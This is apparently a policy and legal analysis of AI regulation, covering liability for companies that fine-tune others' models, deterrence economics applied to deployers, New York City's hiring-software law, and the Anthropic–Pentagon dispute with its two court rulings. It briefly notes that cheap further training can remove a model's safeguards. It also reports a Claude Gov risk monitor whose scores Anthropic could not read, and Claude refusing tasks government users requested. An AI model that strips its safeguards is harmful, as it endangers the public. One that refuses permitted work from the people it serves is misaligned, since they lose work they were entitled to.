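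By regulating the companies that modify models, a government could act directly against whoever created the danger, and even a simple duty to register would let it know who is modifying what. But there are many such companies. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Small firms would find the rules expensive, and a firm with only hosted access may be unable to tell that it has damaged a safeguard.

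Another option is to make developers responsible for what their customers might do to a model. The law could require them to test likely modifications, vet customers, monitor further training or leave a safety margin. Developers are fewer and richer than their customers, and some already do these things. However, the regulator would have no direct power over a customer that caused harm, and a developer might escape the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training. Developers might also protect themselves by banning useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods. Many of these duties would be impractical for open-weight models.

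Instead of adding new duties, the government could publish voluntary guidance and clarify how the ordinary law on compensation for harm applies. This costs little, and compensation law can cover dangers that rule-makers did not foresee. But it works only after someone has been hurt, and the injured person may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone. They say a government that regulates developers should require them to plan for modifications, and should add duties for the companies that modify models only if there is evidence of a need. They found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from a modified model.

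If the need arises, the rules would cover only companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reason to believe they have made it unacceptably dangerous. Such a company would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or that it has taken effective measures against it.

This test is better aimed than one based only on computing power. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reports that the European Commission's guidelines set a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Williams and colleagues report that further training typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so a company could remove a model's safeguards while staying far below the threshold.

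### Who can prevent the harm

Another way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this principle from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law. When several parties could each reduce the harm, a rule that exempts one of them encourages that party to do too little. The developer that stops investing under the 0.49 floor is an example.

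It is often unclear which party to bind. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about flaws that arose further up the supply chain, and that nobody sees the whole chain. A hospital, for example, knows which patients its software will cover, while the developer knows which kinds of text its model tends to get wrong.

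*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides an AI product into layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and proposes that whoever controls the layer that failed should be liable. A deployer would not be responsible for layers it cannot control, even if it were named as the system's owner. If the note-summarising software invented a dose because of a fault in the underlying model, the model's developer would be liable. If the software company had removed a check that would have caught the error, it would be liable too.

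An error may come from how two layers work together, and the injured patient is poorly placed to show which one failed. *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) lists fragmented liability as one of four characteristic risks when one company further trains another's model.

Contracts can also shift the cost after the law has assigned it, as the indemnity in Anthropic's commercial terms does. A law that made developers liable to patients might therefore affect developers less than expected, unless it limited such clauses or the customer could not pay.

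### Medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Williams and colleagues also compare AI with industries in which one company changes or passes on another's product. A company that wants to sell a generic medicine must first show regulators that the medicine is equivalent to the original. In the EU and the UK, a company can make a minor change to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval in advance for a major change.

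Aviation works similarly. An aircraft needs a certificate before anyone can fly it commercially, and a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplementary one. The company has to test how the part affects the whole aircraft, because a sound part can still make an aircraft unsafe. A very extensive change may need a completely new certificate.

The law puts duties on suppliers of some chemicals. EU companies that sell ingredients for explosives must report suspicious purchases and check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose. In the United States, makers of food additives must include directions for safe use, much as providers of high-risk AI systems must in the EU. EU food companies also have to know who supplied each product and whom they sold it to, so that regulators can trace contamination.

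The analogy with medicines and aircraft is weaker than it looks, because regulators in those industries can compare an altered product with an original they have already approved as safe enough. Most AI models have no such approval, although a developer's safety case could provide a starting point.

The chemical rules are closer to what developers can already do with hosted access, as when Anthropic vets security firms before giving them its less restricted models. The rules would be much harder to apply to open weights, where there are no buyers to check.

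### Deployers who change nothing

The proposals of Williams and colleagues could apply to Larkspur, which builds software around a model, but not to a clinic that buys the finished note-summarising software and switches it on. The clinic also differs from the deployer in Laufer's model because it can do little to improve the product.

A clinic that uses AI to summarize medical notes controls which patients' notes go through the software, whether a doctor reads the summary before acting on it, and whether anyone reports the errors. The developer cannot do these things for the clinic, so duties on the developer cannot replace duties on the clinic. But making the clinic responsible for the model's general safety would be pointless, because it could comply only by refusing to buy the software.

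The developer might become careless if it knew that a doctor had to check every summary its software produced. Doctors who check hundreds of summaries a week will miss some errors, and they will miss more if the software makes more. A duty on the clinic to review summaries therefore works better when the developer also has to keep errors rare.

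## When a reluctant deployer complies

Whether a deployer obeys a condition it dislikes depends largely on how burdensome compliance is, what it stands to lose if it is caught, and how easily it can escape the condition. For example, a clinic can tell its doctors to review every summary its software writes and then do nothing when they stop, because reviews take time and outsiders can't see whether they happen.

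### Comply, evade or leave

The standard account comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money elsewhere. The expected value of an offence is:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is what the offender gains, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. A *risk-neutral* offender cares only about the average amount of money they can expect, so the expression reduces to Y − pf.

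A deployer that ignores a safety condition gains the cost of compliance, C, because it does not pay it. If S is the sanction and p the chance that somebody detects the breach and punishes it, a risk-neutral deployer does better by breaking the condition whenever C is greater than pS. Many deployers can also exit, at some cost X. So a deployer complies only when:

C ≤ the smaller of pS and X

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional start-up with a chatbot for teenagers, would have to spend $200,000 a year on age checks and a crisis protocol, and the sanction for going without them is $1 million.

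| Chance of detection in a year | Expected sanction | Cost of exit | Larkspur's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | No practical exit | Evade |
| 25% | $250,000 | No practical exit | Comply |
| 25% | $250,000 | $100,000 | Exit |

If Larkspur has no exit, it breaks even at a 20% chance of detection. A government could hire enough inspectors to reach that figure, or leave the chance at 5% and raise the sanction to $4 million. Becker shows that if offenders are risk neutral, imposing a larger fine less often is cheaper, because catching people costs money while a fine only transfers it.

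Large fines work badly against small companies, which cannot lose more than they own. If Larkspur is worth $300,000, a $4 million fine deters it no more than a $300,000 fine, and the chance of detection would have to be about 67% before complying cost less than risking the fine.

Becker also notes that people with experience of the courts commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In the model this is true only of offenders who like risk, and the early studies Becker cites, on seven serious crimes in the United States, fit that pattern. However, studies of crimes such as burglary are weak evidence about software companies. A firm that fears a ruinous fine dislikes risk, so severity should deter it more than certainty does.

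Mistakes by the enforcer also weaken deterrence. Suppose Larkspur faces a 25% chance of the $1 million sanction if it breaks the rule and a 10% chance if it complies, because inspectors or automatic safeguards sometimes penalize compliant firms. Complying then reduces its expected sanction by $150,000, which is less than the cost of complying.

Exit can still protect users, depending on what the deployer does next. If Larkspur switches to a supplier that requires no safeguards, its teenage users are no safer, but if it stops serving teenagers, the condition has protected them, though they also lose the service. An authority that wants deployers to comply rather than leave can try to make exit less attractive, usually by widening the condition's reach, for example through a statute that applies wherever the users are.

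### Comparing the tools

A fine sets S in advance, so it is possible to calculate how likely detection must be to make compliance worthwhile. Halden, the fictional Dutch lender, would face a fine of at most €1.2 million under the EU's AI Act for dropping its loan-officer reviews. If the reviews cost €120,000 a year, they would be worth keeping at the maximum fine if the chance of detection were above 10%. But if the authority usually fined a tenth of the maximum, it would have to catch every lender that dropped the reviews to make them worth keeping.

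A company that loses a permit can lose the whole business that depends on it, so a small chance of losing one may be enough to make it comply. Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide after California restricted only those in the state.

Losing access to a model is a weaker threat than it sounds. The deployer's loss is roughly the expense and effort of moving to another model, plus the damage from being cut off without warning. If moving is easy, the deployer can also leave rather than comply. A developer whose only sanction is to close accounts therefore has little hold over such a customer, however closely it monitors the traffic. FoloToy, a toymaker that OpenAI suspended, soon had its bear running on another company's platform.

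Audits raise p if the auditor is honest and somebody acts on the result. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, cites air pollution research that found false data from both regulated firms and their outside auditors.

Whistleblowers raise p for breaches that leave no trace outside the company. Halden's loan officers know that the reviews have stopped, even though the regulator cannot see it. In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged workers to report dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri (2026), in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes complaints through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. This probably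 works best at large companies, where many people know what is going on, because a report from a company as small as Larkspur would put all four employees under suspicion.

A company that reports an incident raises its own chance of punishment, so the expected cost of hiding an incident has to be higher than the cost of reporting it. Suppose a report would bring Halden an investigation costing €100,000, while concealment carries a €1 million fine and a 5% chance of discovery. Halden would expect to lose €50,000 by keeping quiet and €100,000 by reporting, so it would keep quiet. Leniency for firms that report would help, as would a higher chance that someone else, such as a whistleblower, reveals the incident.

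### Ignorance, incapacity, reputation and habit

The formula describes a company that knows the rule, can obey it and cares only about money. Some deployers have never heard of the rule, so a larger fine won't affect them until someone tells them about it, and a letter may be enough. *Null Compliance* describes firms that avoid finding out things that might expose them to lawsuits. A letter won't change that, because not knowing costs these firms less.

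Others know the rule but cannot comply. An employer that rents its hiring software typically cannot see how the software works or what data trained it, and neither can the auditor it hires. Raising S on such an employer makes it either stop using the tool or keep using it and hope that nobody notices. Requiring the vendor to supply the information might work better, in line with the principle of binding whoever can prevent the harm.

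Some firms comply even when the expected fine is close to zero, because customers or staff would think less of them if they didn't. The regulator doesn't control this reputational loss, which follows only from breaches that outsiders can see. Parents may notice that a chatbot never asked their child's age, but hardly anyone would notice that a lender deleted its logs after three months. Cautious firms sometimes go further than the law requires. *Null Compliance* lists this as one reason counts of compliant firms can mislead, since some firms follow a rule that may not apply to them.

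Habit also matters, particularly in big organisations. Once a personnel department has set its system to send every applicant a notice, nobody recalculates the chance of being caught each month to decide whether to continue. Becker's model can account for this through a catch-all term that includes a person's willingness to break the law, which education can change. But routine can preserve evasion just as well, as in a clinic where no doctor has ever reviewed a summary.

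### Starting with persuasion

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a way to deal with such mixed motives in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The regulator starts by persuading, since many firms will comply once they understand what it wants. If a firm ignores it, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally suspension and revocation of the firm's permit. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because they expect most cases to end near the bottom.

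They argue that a regulator will make willing firms resentful if it treats every firm as a calculating offender, but will fail with firms that have no goodwill if it relies on goodwill alone. Persuasion works on reluctant firms because harsher steps follow if they refuse. In the formula, S starts small and grows for a firm that keeps refusing, and inspectors can spend their time on the few firms that do.

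The approach needs a regulator that meets the same firm repeatedly and remembers what the firm did last time. It also works poorly where one lapse can do grave harm, since a warning letter after a child's death comes too late. And its harshest sanctions must be ones the regulator would really use. New York City's law on hiring software has modest penalties, and for its first two years the city seldom went beyond persuasion.

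### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an *automated employment decision tool*, meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends people in a way that substantially assists or replaces human judgement about hiring or promotion. An employer may not use one unless:

- an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year;
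- the employer has published a summary of the latest audit on its website;
- it has told each candidate who lives in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer need not take any particular action after a bad audit, although it must still obey the ordinary laws against discrimination. The law requires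 the employer to have the audit done and places no such duty on the vendor that made the tool.

New York City (2022) set penalties of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but adds that the law does not make clear whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting.

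The law took effect in January 2023, and the city began to enforce it that July.

#### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* reports an attempt to measure compliance from outside. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and removed documents that were not audit reports or notices. They also emailed the employers with help from Consumer Reports and found two more audit reports that way.

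The study found 18 employers (5%) with an audit report and 13 (3%) with a notice. Eleven had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

It would be easy to read these figures as showing that 95% of employers broke the law, and the researchers reject that reading. They coined the phrase "null compliance" for a case where nobody outside can tell whether a missing document is a breach. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document:

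1. The employer doesn't use such a tool.
2. It uses one but has never heard of the law.
3. It uses one and has decided that the law does not cover it.
4. It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor.
5. It has an audit and has chosen not to publish it.
6. It sends the notice by post or email.
7. It has posted the document somewhere hard to find.

A missing notice may be lawful. The city's guide allows employers to send notice by mail or email, and the students never submitted an application, so they could not have received one. A missing audit summary is more suspicious, because an employer that uses a covered tool has to post the summary on its website. But an outsider would have to know that the employer uses one to tell whether the missing summary is a violation.

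The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs, and warehouses or restaurants may behave differently. But the study does show that a determined applicant who spent half an hour looking would rarely find anything. The law was supposed to help applicants by letting them see the results and decide whether to apply.

The third explanation is that employers can easily avoid the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can avoid coverage by giving the score slightly less weight, or by saying that it does. Two employers could run identical software on the same applicant, and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said that the law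 did not apply to them. Another said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. In that case the law ended the practice it was meant to regulate, and nobody knows whether the people now reading the applications are fairer than the software.

The published audits also reported very good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers seem to have published mainly the good results, though the researchers stress that their data cannot prove this.

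The formula makes this choice easy to understand. For an employer with a poor audit, the costs of compliance include the risk that applicants or the federal government will use the audit against it in a discrimination case. *Null Compliance* suggests that such cases can cost much more than the city's fines, though the employer in its example settled for $365,000 in 2023, less than the theoretical maximum fine. But employers compare the cost of a lawsuit with the fine they expect, and for two years they had little reason to expect any fine.

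#### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints and questions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. Operators told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

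The Comptroller's staff then repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, involving matters such as the auditors' independence, the data and how companies published the results.

The 32 companies were not typical. According to Timko and Schmidt, all of them had already published an audit, and the department had picked them from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore tested how well the department could spot faults in published documents, and the department did poorly. It did not cover employers that published nothing, which are the harder problem. The Comptroller called the 17 problems only potential violations, and one company can have several, so 17 of the 32 companies did not necessarily break the law.

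As a rough estimate, if a quarter of phone complaints reached the department and it recognised one real problem in 17, about 1.5% of valid complaints would have led to a finding. Even at the yearly maximum fine of $547,500, an employer would have faced an expected sanction of about $8,000, and only if someone had complained.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law and would keep to "an education-first approach". In its reply to the audit, the department said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them. The city's guide also asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never got a notice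 is unlikely to know.

Sources disagree on whether the department could have looked for breaches without a complaint. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the audit's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The text of the law partly supports both views. It lets the city go to court to correct any violation without a complaint, but it gives the department no express power to demand an employer's records.

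The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding unreported breaches, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The promised changes will improve how the department handles complaints, but applicants are still unlikely to complain about an employer that publishes nothing and tells them nothing.

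The department has since come under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026) reported that he had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer agency. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers that quiet enforcement does not mean low risk. If employers believe such warnings, compliance may improve before the city fines anyone, because deployers act on the p they expect.

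### A restricted painkiller

Conditions on use were tested earlier in medicine, with some fast-acting forms of the opioid fentanyl that are absorbed through surfaces such as the lining of the mouth. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for sudden bursts of cancer pain in patients whose bodies are already used to opioids. For other patients, a dose can be fatal. In 2011 the FDA began restricting distribution of these drugs through a programme in which prescribers had to enrol, much as security firms have to apply for Anthropic's less restricted models.

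In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) reviewed 4,877 pages of FDA documents, including six yearly assessments, to see how the programme had worked. According to Physician's Weekly, a survey a year after the programme started found that 11.6% of 302 prescribers and 7.9% of 302 pharmacists wrongly thought the drugs could be given to patients without opioid tolerance. After five years, between 34.6% and 55.4% of the patients who received the drugs, depending on the product, were not opioid-tolerant.

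Most prescribers in the survey gave the right answer on the central condition, yet a large share of patients should not have had the drug. Ignorance probably explains only part of this gap, and the programme's sanctions may explain more of it. The programme had a plan for dealing with non-compliance, but after five years there was no evidence that any prescriber had been struck off for unsuitable prescribing, according to Hasty and Fisher (2019), in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) program*. A prescriber could therefore reasonably treat the expected sanction, pS, as zero, however large S was on paper.

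The figures on patients come from insurance claims, which can miss opioids that a patient got some other way, so a few of those patients may have been tolerant after all. The figures also cannot show how doctors would have prescribed without the programme. A second study that year, Psychiatric News' *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (2019), reports that prescriptions fell in the programme's first year and then rose nearly to their old level. Prescribers may have been careful until they learned that nothing happened to those who weren't, but the trend alone cannot confirm this.

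The FDA noted in a 2018 background paper that the companies that sold the drugs also supplied the assessments of whether the programme worked. AI developers are in a similar position when they police customers who pay them. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor who loses the right to prescribe one painkiller can prescribe others, whereas a company built on one model may have more at stake. In 2019 the FDA announced new requirements for the programme, and Healio (2019) reported that Caleb Alexander, one of the JAMA study's researchers, wanted the agency to be more active in designing such programmes.

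### Who does the checking

In both cases the authority had a rule and a sanction but made little use of them. In New York City, this was partly because the department lacked capacity. Mayuga told the council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law. The city's technology office could have helped, but the department mostly did not ask.

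Investigative capacity limits p. Suppose ten investigators can each finish six cases a year, and a rule covers 3,000 companies. If they choose cases at random, each company has a 2% chance of being investigated, and the sanction has to be 50 times the cost of compliance to deter anyone. Good tips let the same ten people do much better by focusing on companies that have probably done something wrong. A complaint line that loses three calls in four therefore does more damage than the loss of a few investigators.

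New York State is now building its own capacity. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which will lead the office's enforcement of AI safety laws and provide technical expertise for its other investigations (Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026)). According to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), ASSET appears to be the first state enforcement team in the country to work only on AI, and the office was still hiring lawyers for it in late November.

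The best-known law it will enforce, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, will require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures and report serious incidents from January 1, 2027. It does not apply to companies merely because they deploy AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the deadline for reports as 72 hours after the developer identifies an incident, and the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only a handful of companies make such models, so a small unit could watch each of them closely, but it could not watch every employer or clinic in the state that uses AI as closely.

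Other laws on the unit's list do apply to deployers. One requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human and to make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts. New York's data security law covers companies that use AI, like any other companies. The state's new law on chatbots and children, which starts to apply in 2027, carries much heavier penalties than the city's $1,500 a day. According to the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), the Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. A shutdown would put Larkspur out of business, so even a modest chance of a lawsuit might make the safeguards worth paying for.

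## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over conditions of use

New York's employers could ignore the city's hiring law because hardly anyone was checking. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was in a similar position with Anthropic's rules on military use, since Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude. The department nevertheless demanded that Anthropic remove the rules. When Anthropic insisted on keeping two of them, the government excluded it from military supply. In August 2026 a court in California found the government's treatment of Anthropic unlawful, and in September a court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different statute.

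### The terms before the dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access through Anthropic's partners to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and used it. That July Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's security agency also cleared the company for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

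The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It continued to ban mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick out a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself.

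The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov contained a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. If the department had broken the rules, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a whistleblower.

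### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", including those Anthropic's usage policy would forbid. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

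On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract to buy AI services. From then on, the department expected its suppliers to accept a standard term, roughly as developers expect small customers to accept theirs.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. It argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold a person's travel records, purchases and public posts in separate files. A model could combine such files for millions of people, and a clause limiting use to lawful purposes might allow it. Anthropic objected to use in weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Better models could eventually resolve that objection, but the surveillance objection would remain unless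 the law changed.

The sides also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Michael later called this a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy. Offering exceptions loosens a ban, but Michael had a point about the method, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't easily wait for a software company to respond.

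Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. The court described the private talks as respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Amodei argued for "bright red lines" in a public essay in January and gave an interview to the New York Times in February. Hegseth was quoted as saying that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

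### The deadline

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He said that the department had other vendors who had never raised those concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

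Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

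The first threat implies that Claude is too risky to use, while the second implies that it is too important to lose. The department never carried out the second, so no court had to decide whether the Act lets the government force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects or to train a new one without its usual limits. The department already had a working version of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, so the Act would have been useful mainly for getting later models and for using the current one without breaking a contract.

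On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to make the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

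Agencies with no part in the dispute started removing Claude the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it, and the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs soon followed. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

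Michael later wrote a four-page memorandum to justify the designation, on March 2. Hegseth signed it on March 3, and the letter reached Anthropic on March 4. Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, allegedly asked for an approval role, and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he wrote, Anthropic's leadership questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. On the morning of March 4, Michael also sent Amodei new contract language and told him "we are very close here". The next day, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

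### Two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. The second statute, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
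| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Exclusion upheld 2 to 1, September 25 |

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California suspended all the measures before her while the case went on, but left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On April 8, however, the Washington court refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department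 of War*.

### The California ruling

Lin's main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. A company that claims retaliation has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way even without the speech.

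The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Hegseth's post attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum relied on its behaviour in the press. The government had also told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that the government would still have considered Anthropic a risk if it had accepted the clause.

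The evidence on motive is less one-sided than the ruling suggests. Anthropic's refusal and its public statement came almost simultaneously, so the timing doesn't show which one prompted the government's response. Trump also complained in his post that the company was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service", which is an objection to the contract terms. Lin took the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the department to mean public pressure, because the private talks were polite. But a supplier can also apply pressure by refusing to sign.

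Lin's other findings are harder to dispute. The government acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and a response could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during a battle, but it had no means of doing so on the department's isolated system. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer defended the claim that Anthropic might disable Claude.

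She also held that section 3252 did not apply. It concerns adversaries who would sabotage or subvert a system, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic planned to do so. The statute also did not let Hegseth tell defence contractors to stop all business with the company. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for speaking but does not protect its two bans, since Lin accepted that the department may buy from whomever it likes. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the Washington case, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Anthropic had reserved that control only on paper, at least for the models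 the department was already running. The Washington court gave more weight to what the company might do with the next model.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit rejected all of Anthropic's challenges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. To exclude a supplier under section 4713, an agency head must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to reduce a supply chain risk and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency must normally notify the supplier and hear its response first, but it can postpone both if national security is urgently at stake.

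The central question was whether Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude. The majority held that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating its design and operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that on this reading the statute covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons. The majority therefore did not have to find that Anthropic was hostile.

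The DC Circuit's ruling rested mainly on three facts: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, so that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

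The California record weakens two of these points. The refusals it describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using Claude Gov. An Anthropic executive had commented on the overseas operation to a software vendor, but Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

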